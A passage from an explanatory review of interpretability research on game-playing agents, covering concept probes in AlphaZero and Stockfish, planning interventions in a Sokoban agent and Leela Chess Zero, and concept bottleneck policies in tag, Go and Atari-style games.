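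Some concepts never become readable, especially those involving pawns. For example, probes did poorly at every layer when predicting how many of a side's pawns stand on squares of the same colour as its bishop. A program this strong probably uses such information, so the probe may well be at fault. Pawns usually outnumber every other type of piece, so a probe needs many weights to track them, and the L1 penalty discourages using many weights.

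The difference in material between the two sides, a simple count of the pieces weighted by their value, shows how much this penalty matters. It is a weighted sum of the input, so an unrestricted linear probe could compute it perfectly from the board. The penalised probe couldn't predict it well until AlphaZero had been trained. The network learned to gather information that was already on the board into a few activations, where the penalised probe could read it.

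### Twelve positions with a queen to take

McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05% of test positions (about 15) where a probe on layer 10 of the final network made its largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was more favorable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

These are positions in the middle of an exchange. Suppose Black has just captured White's queen with its own queen, and White is about to recapture. A simple piece count puts White a queen down, although the two sides will be level a move later. Stockfish's evaluation function can make this mistake without harm because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network has to take the recapture into account. The probe's prediction, which is based on AlphaZero's activations, seems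 to reflect the recapture too.

McGrath and colleagues call this a "difference of opinion" between the engines. They say it was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, and that they didn't adjust the cutoff, so they probably weren't picking a lucky example. Still, it is one pattern in a dozen positions, and they expect most probe errors to be just errors. The example is most useful as a warning that r² can fall below 1 because the network encodes more than the formula, not only because it encodes less.

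### Which concepts predict AlphaZero's evaluation?

McGrath and colleagues also used concepts to predict the output of AlphaZero's value head. Their model is

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the values of the concepts in a position, each w is a weight, and b is a constant. The function tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to +1, like the value head's own output. They fitted the weights on 100,000 positions, minimising the average absolute difference between v̂ and AlphaZero's value, and did this again for each checkpoint.

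The first analysis used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights on these differences were close to the piece values that beginners learn, where a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. AlphaZero learned these values only from the results of its own games.

They then used six of Stockfish's broader concepts, scaled so that the weights were comparable. Material came first, followed by king safety, threats and mobility, whose weights grew substantially only from 32,000 steps onwards, when probes for many of these concepts also started to succeed. The exact timing is less certain. In the preprint, material comes into use at 16,000 steps and space (control of safe squares near the centre) comes into use late. In the journal version, which adds error bars from three training runs, the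 weights for both material and space are already distinguishable from zero at 2,000 steps. In both versions, material comes before king safety and mobility.

Imbalance gets almost no weight in the regression and also fades from the later layers, so McGrath and colleagues think it plays no direct part in the evaluation. But imbalance and material overlap, since both are calculated from the pieces on the board, and the regression may give material weight that would otherwise go to imbalance, so the near-zero weight is weak evidence that AlphaZero ignores imbalance.

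### Openings and Kramnik's commentary

AlphaZero's opening moves change at about the same time as its concepts. An untrained network gives all 20 possible first moves about the same probability. After about 25,000 training steps it quickly comes to prefer moving the king's or queen's pawn two squares, and by 60,000 steps it has adopted many of the standard replies. McGrath and colleagues suspect that it needs concepts such as material and mobility before it can recognise a good opening. The timing alone can't show whether learning these concepts caused the change in openings, because so much else changes in the same period.

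The earliest recorded human games nearly all begin with the king's pawn, and players added other first moves over the centuries, while AlphaZero starts with every move and narrows them down. McGrath and colleagues measure this variety by entropy, which is higher when choices are more varied. The entropy of human first moves rose from 0.33 bits in games before 1800 to 1.87 bits in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century, while AlphaZero's fell from 4.32 bits to about 2.86. The comparison is rather unfair, since the human records come from fairly expert players and AlphaZero's include its games as a complete beginner.

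Different training runs can also settle on different openings. In the Ruy Lopez, Black has two main replies that experts now consider about equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and the other two strongly preferred the alternative. But the concept plots matched in the two runs that McGrath and colleagues probed, so AlphaZero seems to learn similar concepts each time, even when it prefers different moves.

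Kramnik commented on games between checkpoints before he had seen the other results. He thought the network at 16,000 training steps had only a crude understanding of material, and it lost all 100 games to the version at 32,000. That version won one and lost 79 of its 100 games against the version at 64,000, which Kramnik attributed mainly to king safety. The value regression found the same order, with material before king safety. Kramnik's commentary is a useful check on that result, but it is one expert's impression, and he co-authored the study.

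Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term positional play. To test this, the researchers had checkpoints play 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from quieter ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero improved by 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quieter ones. This difference is too small to settle whether Kramnik was right.

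### Stockfish's own neural network

Stockfish now also uses a neural network, which allows a comparison with a very different kind of program. Before their work on missing concepts, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) examined the network in Stockfish 14.1 in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*. That version still included Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation function, so they could compare it with the network on the same 100,000 positions.

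Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the developers trained the first version of this network to reproduce a moderate-depth search's evaluations of millions of positions. For version 14, they used billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions more evaluated by Stockfish. The announcement of version 14.1 mentions a more advanced architecture but no new training data. Since the network didn't learn from scratch by playing against itself, human concepts may have reached it through Stockfish's own evaluations, so finding them there is weaker evidence than finding them in AlphaZero.

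The network is much shallower than AlphaZero's, and Pálsson and Björnsson probed only its input and its first hidden layer. Every concept was easier to read from the hidden layer than from the input. The probe's score more than quadrupled for "winnable", a term that lowers the evaluation of endgames that are hard to win, but hardly changed for space.

They also measured how much each handcrafted concept helps to predict the two evaluations. They used the Shapley value, which here is the average increase in r² from adding the concept, across all the sets of other concepts it could join.

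| Concept | Handcrafted evaluation | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| All 13 concepts | 1.000 | 0.749 |

The handcrafted evaluation is the sum of its concepts, so they explain all of it. For the network, Pálsson and Björnsson write that the concepts explain less than 50% of the variation. That conflicts with their Shapley values, which should add up to the total r² and come to about 75%. With either figure, the handcrafted concepts leave a good part of the network's evaluation unexplained.

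Stockfish's formula for king safety contributes very little to predicting the network's evaluation, and probes for king safety also do poorly. But when Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the network and Stockfish's handcrafted function disagreed about which side was clearly better, they found that the network evaluated attacks on the king more realistically. The handcrafted function often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately. They conclude that the network has its own, more effective way of assessing this danger. The low scores therefore don't show that the network ignores king safety.

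The Stockfish network also recognised forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, without any search. Pálsson and Björnsson point out that it has no policy head, so a network can learn such tactics without also learning to choose moves. This counts against the idea that AlphaZero's look-ahead comes only from training its policy head. However, the Stockfish network learned from evaluations that involved search, so its training still encouraged it to predict what a search would find.

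### What the probes cannot settle

McGrath and colleagues call their choice of Stockfish as the ground truth arbitrary, since another engine, another version of Stockfish or a grandmaster would judge many positions differently. The choice matters little for facts such as whether the king is in check. For threats, which combine a list of attacks with a judgment of how serious each one is, a low score could mean that AlphaZero doesn't compute the attacks or that it weighs them differently. Its high scores for mate threats and queen captures suggest that it does compute the attacks.

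Stockfish's developers have since abandoned this standard, dropping the handcrafted evaluation in version 16.1 in favor of neural networks. Version 18 feeds information about threatened pieces directly into the network, so a probe for threats could succeed on the input before the network had computed anything.

There is also no score at which a concept counts as definitely present. McGrath and colleagues trust sharp rises in r² more than any particular value, and admit that this is a matter of intuition. Scores and playing strength may also rise together without one explaining the other. *Playing Dumb* (2026) reports probes for 172 concepts in Maia-2, a network that imitates human players of a chosen rating. The probes were about equally accurate when the network imitated players rated below 1100 and above 2000, so a network can evidently play like a weak player while encoding what a strong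 player would need.

The most serious limit is that all these results are correlations, including the value regression, which never looks inside the network.

The obvious remedy is to change the concept and see what happens, but it is hard to change one concept on a chessboard without changing others. Suppose a queen stands between its king and an enemy rook. Moving the queen away would stop the rook from capturing it, but would also put the king in check and change many other concepts. McGrath and colleagues suggest changing the network's activations instead of the board, but warn that this could put the network into a state that no real position would produce, where its output might be meaningless.

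## Does an agent use the concepts that can be read from it?

Some agents use the concepts that can be read from them, but a probe can't establish this, because a network can represent a concept that has no effect on what the agent does. The best evidence comes from experiments that change a concept inside the network and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Researchers have done this fairly convincingly for the planned routes of a Sokoban agent and for future moves in Leela Chess Zero. The evidence for AlphaZero is much weaker.

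### A concept that nothing reads

Imagine a DoorKey network whose last hidden layer has just two units. The first, a, is 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is closed. The second, b, is 1 when the door is yellow and 0 when it is any other colour. The network scores the action "move forward" as

score = 4a + 0b

A probe can predict both concepts perfectly from this layer. If a researcher changes a from 1 to 0, the score drops from 4 to 0 and the agent stops walking through the door. Changing b has no effect, so the network doesn't use the door's colour even though it encodes it.

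Anyone can see this from the weights when there are only two units, but the later layers of a real network mix thousands of activations in ways that nobody can follow by eye, so researchers have to run experiments to find out.

Such experiments can also miss a concept that the agent uses. Suppose the layer has a third unit, c, which always equals a but has no effect on the score. A probe for "the door is open" could put all its weight on c, since c predicts the concept just as well. A researcher who changed the activations along the probe's weights would change only c, see no effect, and wrongly conclude that the agent ignores whether the door is open. Finding no change in behaviour is therefore only weak evidence that the agent doesn't use a concept, though a change is good evidence that it does.

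### Hex positions that require the concept

The simplest test checks whether the agent plays as though it had the concept, without changing the network. Lovering and colleagues did this for Hex, alongside their probes. They tested an AlphaZero-style agent for a 9×9 board at 21 checkpoints on nine templates, which are patterns of pieces described in Hex strategy guides. Seven of these help at least one player connect or block. In a bridge, for example, two empty cells lie between a player's pieces, so if the opponent takes one, the player can still connect the pieces by taking the other. The other two templates mark wasted moves. A "dead" cell can't affect the result whoever fills it, and a "captured" cell already effectively belongs to one player.

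For each of the seven useful templates, the researchers generated 100 boards on which the agent could win only by using that template. They put the template in a random place, connected it to the edges that the agent had to join, and arranged the opponent's pieces so that a wrong reply would lose the game. The opponent then attacked the template. For example, if the opponent took one cell of a bridge, the agent had to take the other.

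The positions had to be this drastic because AlphaZero's training rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one position where three bridges already guaranteed a win, the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. An agent that ignores a bridge in such a position may still be able to use one.

By the end of training, the agent could use all seven templates to win. It was worse at avoiding wasted moves, and still filled useless cells in about a quarter of the tests of that skill. Probes for dead and captured cells also scored lower than most others. This makes sense, since a wasted move doesn't change the result when the agent is winning anyway.

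Lovering and colleagues tested the agent both with its tree search and with the policy head alone. With search, the agent began to pass the tests about halfway through training, and the policy head alone began to pass them later. Test results also began to improve before probe accuracy did. They think that search discovers a template by trying out moves, and that the network then learns it because training makes the policy head imitate the search. If so, an agent can win with a bridge before its network encodes bridges, and an explanation based on the network alone would miss the reason for the win.

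The layer where the probes did best also depended on how close a template was to deciding the game. Lovering and colleagues call a template short-term if completing it wins at once, and long-term if it isn't yet connected to the edges. The probes did best on short-term templates in the last layers and on long-term ones in the middle layers, and smaller networks showed the same pattern. Short-term templates may appear later because they feed directly into the choice of move, or because recognising them requires information from the whole board, which takes more layers to combine. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

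Passing these tests is necessary for having a concept, but not sufficient. As Lovering and colleagues admit, an agent could pass them all with the single rule of interrupting a chain that is about to win for the opponent. They also didn't test whether the agent misplays a template on the boards where the probe fails to detect it, or whether altering the network's encoding of a template changes the agent's play. The study shows that the agent encodes bridges and plays them correctly, but not that it uses the encoding to play them.

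### Pushing AlphaZero along a concept vector

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did alter AlphaZero's activations. Their main aim was to find concepts that people have no words for, but they first checked their method on familiar ones. They used a collection of chess puzzles grouped by strategic theme, such as vacating a square for another piece, with 100 positions for each theme. After finding a concept vector for a theme, they "amplified" it by changing a layer's activations z to

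z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

Here v is the concept vector and ‖·‖ means length, so the fraction rescales v to the length of the activations. α, between 0 and 1, controls the size of the whole change, and β controls how much of the concept vector goes in. The best value of β overall was 0.01. The researchers then counted how often the policy head's preferred move, without any search, was one of the puzzle's solutions.

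Amplifying a theme's vector could improve AlphaZero's results on puzzles with that theme. The improvement was largest for the vectors that most reliably separated new positions with the theme from those without it.

This comparison between better and worse vectors is more informative than the improvement itself. When α is 0.1, for example, the formula shrinks the original activations by 10% and adds a vector only 0.1% of their original length. The shrinking alone might change some moves, but it is the same for good and bad vectors, so it can't explain why good ones help more. A good vector might still improve strategic play in general rather than play on its own theme. Adding one theme's vector and scoring the agent on another theme's puzzles would test this.

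### Changing the plan of a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete evidence that an agent uses a concept. The agent plays Sokoban, pushing four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. It can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The agent is "model-free", meaning that, unlike AlphaZero, it has no built-in search and no simulator for trying out moves. Its network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid and updates them three times before each action. Bush and colleagues call each update a tick.

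They probed for two concepts, which apply to single squares:

- Agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't.
- Box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Unlike the concepts in chess and Hex, these describe what the agent will do. The board alone doesn't determine them, so the researchers had to watch the agent finish the level before they could label a square.

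Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, the researchers scored probes by F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and they averaged it over the five possible answers. For box push direction, a linear probe on a square's 32 numbers in the second layer scored about 0.93, compared with 0.25 for a probe on the square's raw contents. The raw-contents probe was at a disadvantage, because it is hard to tell from one square's contents where a box will go. When both probes also received the eight surrounding squares, they scored about 0.95 and 0.52, which is still a large gap.

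The researchers also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of actions to take one step from now, two steps from now and so on. Probes for these actions could read a whole layer at once, but did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The agent seems to store its plan as a map rather than a list.

#### How the plan forms

If we draw the probe's predictions as arrows on the board, they tend to form routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow from tick to tick, both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and often several grow at once. Better routes then replace some of them. In one level, the first route takes a box down a short corridor, where it would block the agent's path. A few ticks later, the arrows follow a longer route that avoids the corridor. In another level, two boxes initially have routes to the same target, and one route then changes to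 a free target.

Bush and colleagues also changed levels while the agent was playing. When they put a wall across a planned route, the agent planned a new route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent only sometimes switched its plan to the shortcut. They suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops revising them.

More time improves the plan. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 ticks, the arrows better predicted what the agent later did. They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor with another box at the far end. The agent could solve at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long, but it had to wait three steps to do so when the corridor was 14 squares long. We'd expect this if a search had to work back along the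 corridor before it could affect the first push.

#### What happened when researchers altered it

The drawings are selected examples, and they don't show that the agent acts on the plan. To test this, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. Normally it takes the short one. They changed the 32 numbers for chosen squares by adding the probe's weights for the answer they wanted:

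g′ = g + w

They added the vector for "never" on the short path. On the first square of the long path, they added the vector for the direction in which the agent would have to enter that square. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long path. In a second set of 200 levels, a box had a short and a long route. As a control, they repeated both experiments with random vectors of similar length.

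| Layer | Agent's path, concept vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, concept vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly from one vector to the next. Presumably, disturbing the short path is sometimes enough to make the agent take the other one. This makes the 56.2% success rate for boxes in the first layer less convincing. The evidence from the third layer is much stronger, with a success rate of 80.6% against 4.1% for random vectors.

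The researchers then tried to make the agent play better on 200 of the corridor levels, none of which it could solve without waiting. They added the vector for stepping into the corridor, the vector for pushing the box out of the way, or both. The agent then solved levels that it otherwise failed. Disruption alone is unlikely to explain this, since random interference with a network seldom makes it solve harder puzzles.

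The results depended on the layer, though. In the second layer, the vector for stepping into the corridor worked very well, but the vector for pushing the box did no better than a random one, even though probes for box push direction score highest there. A high probe score in a layer evidently doesn't mean that changing that layer will affect behaviour.

Bush and colleagues also compared checkpoints from early in training and found that the agent began to benefit from waiting at about the time its encoding of the two concepts became accurate. This fits their other evidence, but it is only a correlation, and many things improve together during training. They leave open whether model-free agents generally learn to plan. Planning is unusually easy to look for in Sokoban, because the network has a set of numbers for every square and the boxes and targets give a search obvious starting points.

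### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

The evidence from chess is less clear-cut, but Jenner and colleagues found that Leela's network uses information about its own future moves. Their probe, described in the previous section, showed only that the network encodes these moves. They tested whether it uses this information by changing the network while it was choosing a move.

The Leela chess network in this study is a transformer, the design behind modern language models. It has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads pass information between squares. Researchers can therefore interfere with the activations of one square, or with one connection between two squares.

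Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't, since these were the most likely to require look-ahead. They made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network. Then they ran Leela on both versions and copied the activations of one square from the altered position into the run on the original, a technique called activation patching. If this makes Leela less likely to choose the winning move, that choice depended on information in the square's original activations.

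The researchers patched the square where Leela's second move will land, after the opponent's reply. In layer 10, this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. (The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a drop of 1.88 takes a move from 50% to 13%.) Of the 61 squares with no obvious part in the puzzle, even the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

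They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the landing square of the second move to the landing square of the first. When they set just this connection to zero, one of roughly 1.5 million such connections, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

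Other heads connect squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart. Jenner and colleagues think these heads help determine what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

The choice of puzzles limits how widely these results apply, and the researchers don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their selection favoured sacrifices, where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as Leela's first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. The effects were weaker in the selected puzzles where the reply landed elsewhere, so some of the findings may be specific to sacrifices.

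### When a preference for safe moves wins

A network can also look ahead correctly and then play a different move. Sandmann and colleagues read a move choice out of every layer of the same network and found puzzles where a middle layer has the right answer but the final output is wrong. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", and in 45.6% of them the winning line ends in checkmate.

The look-ahead itself works in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments, the landing square of Leela's second move still mattered, and so did the connection in layer 12. A probe could predict the second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solves. In 97.0% of cases, Leela's value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela chose. But 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice,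 and in about two thirds of them Leela plays a quiet move instead of the solution.

To find out what changes between the middle layers and the output, the researchers measured which chess concepts each layer's move choices favour. For a concept c, such as Stockfish 8's score for king safety, they computed

Δc = Σₘ π(m)[c(after m) − c(before m)]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and the sum runs over all legal moves. The result is how much the concept would change on average if Leela picked its moves from that layer. Early and middle layers lean towards attacking moves, while late layers increasingly favour moves that protect Leela's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

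They then pushed the activations in a direction that makes Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats. Doing this in layer 13 raised the share of puzzles Leela solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%. Leela newly solved 519 puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before. The same push recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles. Random vectors had much less effect.

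Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. They rule out one alternative, that training simply taught Leela to avoid these moves. On the forgotten puzzles, they ran the search that the policy head is trained to imitate, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the network's failures don't match its training target.

However, the push probably does more than restore lost solutions. With it, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward sacrifices, so a bolder player would solve more of them even if nothing had been overridden. The researchers computed the push's direction from Leela's move preferences and Stockfish's formula rather than from a probe. The result shows that they can make Leela bolder, but not that its network has a concept of "threat" like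 Stockfish's or a chess player's.

The forgotten puzzles make it harder to say what counts as using a concept. In one of them, cutting the connection in layer 12 lowers the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead therefore affects the output, but Leela wouldn't have played the move in either case. If a user asked why Leela made its quiet move, an answer based on the checkmate in its middle layers would describe a real computation, but not the one that led to the move.

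### Do edited activations still mean anything?

McGrath and colleagues warn that an edit may put the network in a state that no real position would produce. This warning seems justified. When Bush and colleagues made their vectors much longer, the agent followed the intended plan less often, probably because the activations had moved too far from their usual values.

Patching copies activations from another real position, so researchers don't have to invent values. This is why Jenner and colleagues worked with altered chess positions. Leela normally also takes in earlier positions from the game, but, as Cruz explains, the team used a version fine-tuned to need only the current one, which makes altered positions simpler to generate. Patching still puts the network in a state that neither position produces, because the activations for one square come from the altered position and those for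 the other 63 come from the original.

Another check uses random vectors of the same size as the concept vector. If they have the same effect, the effect doesn't depend on the concept. I think this control is fairly lenient, because later layers may hardly react to most random directions. A concept vector could therefore have a larger effect just by pointing in a direction that the network is sensitive to. The vector of an unrelated concept would be a stricter control.

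The best evidence that an edit has not just put the network in a meaningless state is a specific improvement that was predicted in advance. A network in such a state should mostly play worse, but after being edited, the Sokoban agent solved levels it had always failed, and Leela gained about four puzzles for each one it lost. Small edits that cause large, predictable changes are also hard to explain as general damage.

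Even then, the researchers' name for a vector may be wrong. In the Sokoban experiment, adding the vector for "never" to a square might affect the network as a wall would, which would also make the agent avoid the square and take the long path. The effects of the direction vectors are harder to explain this way, because these vectors make the agent or a box move in a particular direction.

### Can researchers change one concept at a time?

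Often one concept can't be changed on the board without changing another, as with the queen in the previous section that shields its king from a rook. Editing the agent's activations instead may not help, because concept vectors can overlap. If the vectors for two concepts both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.5, moving the activations 2 units along the first also moves them 1 unit along the second. If the agent then changes its move, either concept could be responsible.

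Researchers could remove the overlap by pushing only along the part of the first vector that is independent of the second. But the edit might then represent the queen as having left and its king as being as safe as before, which is impossible in this position. Separating two linked concepts more cleanly may therefore make the result less like a real game.

Sometimes the network can repair the inconsistency itself. In the Sokoban experiment, the researchers edited only a few squares, and after several steps the arrows on the rest of the board had changed to fit the new path. This happens because the network keeps updating its plan. In a chess network that runs once per move, only the layers after the edit can adjust.

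Another option is to change linked concepts together, as Rountree and colleagues do for an aircraft trained by reinforcement learning to follow another. Its four concepts form two pairs, lead or lag pursuit and climb or dive, and exactly one of each pair applies at any time. To switch from "climb" to "dive", for example, the researchers replace the network's representations of both concepts with those from a similar real state in which the aircraft is diving. The resulting combination of labels is therefore always one that occurs in the data.

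Rountree and colleagues then measure how much each concept contributes when the action changes. If the aircraft is in lead pursuit both before and after it switches from climbing to diving, "lag pursuit" should contribute nothing. In an earlier type of network they tested, it contributed a lot. That network predicted the pursuit concepts with 91.2% accuracy and climb or dive with 98.2%, but the concepts that applied carried only 50.0% of the effect on the action. Two of the four concepts always apply, so an effect spread evenly over all four would give the same share. In their own design, the share was 94.5%.

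Wrong labels can do similar damage that is not visible in the concept accuracy. When the researchers corrupted 10% of the labels in another set of runs with the new design, the share fell from 97.3% to 71.6%, but the network still predicted the concepts correctly about 96% of the time.

All of these figures describe a wrapper, a second network that the researchers train to predict the concepts from the original agent's last hidden layer and to copy the agent's actions using only those concepts. The figures show which concepts the wrapper's actions depend on, but the original agent may choose the same actions for other reasons.

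## How does a policy that must decide through named concepts work?

In a concept bottleneck policy, the concept predictor g computes the values of named concepts from the state, and the action model f receives only those values as input. Researchers therefore know where the concepts are without probing for them, but they still have to check whether f uses each one.

### One decision by hand

A DoorKey agent has picked up the key and is facing the closed door. Its action model, invented for this example, scores each action using two concepts: d, the predicted probability that the door is open, and k, the predicted probability that the key is still on the floor. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

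| Action | Score | Predicted values (d = 0.9, k = 0.1) | After correction (d = 0, k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | 4d − 2 | 1.6 | −2.0 |
| Unlock the door | 2 − 4d − 4k | −2.0 | 1.6 |
| Turn back for the key | 4k − 2 | −1.6 | −1.6 |

The concept predictor wrongly gives the door a 90% chance of being open, so the agent walks into it. The image doesn't change, so an agent without memory will do the same at every following step. A user who looks at the two concept values can see the mistake at once. She can overwrite 0.9 with 0, which is called a concept intervention. The action model then recomputes its scores, and the agent unlocks the door.

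Interventions can also show what the agent would have done in a different situation. With d at 0 and k set to 1, turning back for the key scores 2 and both other actions score −2, so the agent would have gone back if the key had still been on the floor.

Koh and colleagues point out that an intervention changes a predicted value, not the thing being predicted. Their example is swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the predicted swelling can improve a model's arthritis grade, but making a patient's knee swell wouldn't give them arthritis. Similarly, overwriting d in DoorKey doesn't open the door.

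### Training the two parts

Training has to make the policy act well and make its concept values correct, so the loss has two terms:

L = −E[A · log π(a | s)] + λ Σᵢ Lᵢ(ĉᵢ, cᵢ)

The first term is standard in reinforcement learning. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and A, the advantage, is how much better that action turned out than the agent's average result from s. Lowering this term makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse ones less likely. The second term compares each predicted concept ĉᵢ with its true value cᵢ, using squared error for graded concepts and cross-entropy for yes-or-no concepts. The weight λ sets how much this second term counts, and at λ = 0 the bottleneck is an ordinary layer that isn't trained to match the named concepts.

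Minimising both terms at once is called joint training. The alternative is to train the concept predictor first, freeze it, and then train the action model on its predictions. In Koh and colleagues' bird task, joint training got 19.9% of birds wrong, compared with 24.3% for separate training and 17.5% for a standard network. Joint training improves accuracy by letting the task reshape the concept values, but *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that it makes interventions less effective. One reason is leakage, where the values can come to carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found this in jointly trained models.

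The choice of training method may matter less in reinforcement learning, though there is little evidence. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) compared both methods in a multi-agent cooking game, and both earned about the same reward. With separate training, the concept predictor is frozen, so it may be inaccurate in the new states an agent reaches as it improves.

### A game of tag

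Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained bottleneck policies jointly for a game between two teams of two, three or five robots. The attackers try to reach a goal and the defenders try to stop them. A robot can put an opponent out of play by facing it at close range and tagging it. Only the defenders learned, while the attackers followed a script and either approached from the left or right or moved at random.

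The defenders' network receives the position, velocity and orientation of every robot, and whether it has been tagged. From these it predicts five kinds of concept:

- Range is whether an opponent is close enough to tag.
- Strategy is which of the three scripts the attackers are following.
- Target is the opponent that the robot should pursue.
- Orientation is the angle to each opponent.
- Position is the distance to each opponent.

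The researchers compared three policies. The "hard" policy decides from these concepts alone. The "soft" policy uses only Range, Strategy and Target, plus a residual, which is a set of unnamed numbers that bypass the concepts. The researchers keep the residual uncorrelated with the concepts so that it doesn't duplicate them. The third policy has no concepts. For the corrected scores below, a program replaced any wrong concept values with the true ones at every step.

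| Policy | 2 against 2 | 3 against 3 | 5 against 5 | Real robots, 2 against 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 83% | 74% | 78% | 25% |
| Hard, corrected | 84% | 80% | 86% | 95% |
| Soft | 51% | 55% | 32% | 10% |
| Soft, corrected | 55% | 57% | 40% | 0% |
| No concepts | 19% | 16% | 31% | 35% |

The labels probably explain much of why the hard policy, despite its restriction, wins four times as often as the policy without concepts. From them, the hard policy learned which facts matter, including the attackers' strategy. The policy without concepts had to work everything out from rewards, and it got stuck driving in circles and tagging constantly. Koh and colleagues controlled for this effect with a standard network that predicted the concepts as a side task but didn't have to decide through them. It had the lowest error of all their bird models, at 16.2%. Comparing the three tag policies doesn't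 separate the benefit of the labels from that of the bottleneck, so it is weak evidence that a bottleneck itself improves play.

When the researchers moved the policies from simulation to four small wheeled robots without further training, the hard policy won only 5 of 20 games. Its concept predictions had become less accurate. The mean squared error for Orientation, for example, had risen from 0.10 to 3.48. With corrected concept values, the policy won 19 of 20 games, so the action model still worked and the concept predictor was at fault. It would be much harder to tell which part of an ordinary network had failed.

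But no person could have made these corrections. The program had a motion capture system and knew the attackers' script, and it could correct all 13 concept values for every defender at every step. Correcting fewer concepts helped less. The team won 80% of its games when the program corrected only Orientation and Position, and 20% when it corrected only the other three. (With 20 games each, that 20% is just one win fewer than with no corrections.)

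Zabounidis and colleagues also set concepts to chosen values, whether or not those values were true. When they set Range to "within range", the robots tagged much more often. When they set Strategy to "left", the defenders moved to intercept attackers on that side. When they gave both defenders the same Target, the defenders won less. Like the test in the previous section, this checks whether the policy uses a concept, but it doesn't require finding the right direction in activation space.

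*Prism* (2026) reports a similar test in Go, with a policy that assigns each position to one concept and chooses its move based on that concept. Replacing the assigned concept with another changed the move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. The researchers also replaced the agent's moves with random ones wherever a given concept applied. Doing this for the most common concept, which covered 33.0% of positions, lowered the win rate against the program GnuGo by 9.4 percentage points. Doing it for another concept, which covered only 15.4% of positions, lowered the win rate by 48.2 points. These drops show how much good moves matter in each concept's positions, so a user shouldn't judge a concept's importance by how often it appears in explanations.

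### From objects to relations to actions

Many decisions in video games depend on how objects relate to each other, such as whether the ball is above or below the paddle. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) therefore introduces Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), which have three layers and use several bottlenecks in a row.

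The first layer lists the objects on the screen with their type, size, colour, and current and previous position. The second applies fixed formulas to these properties to get relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. The third chooses the action. As an invented example, suppose the paddle is at height 100 and the ball is at 120, and the ball was at 114 one step earlier. The second layer computes a distance of 20 and a speed of 6, and the third might move the paddle towards the ball because the distance is greater than 5.

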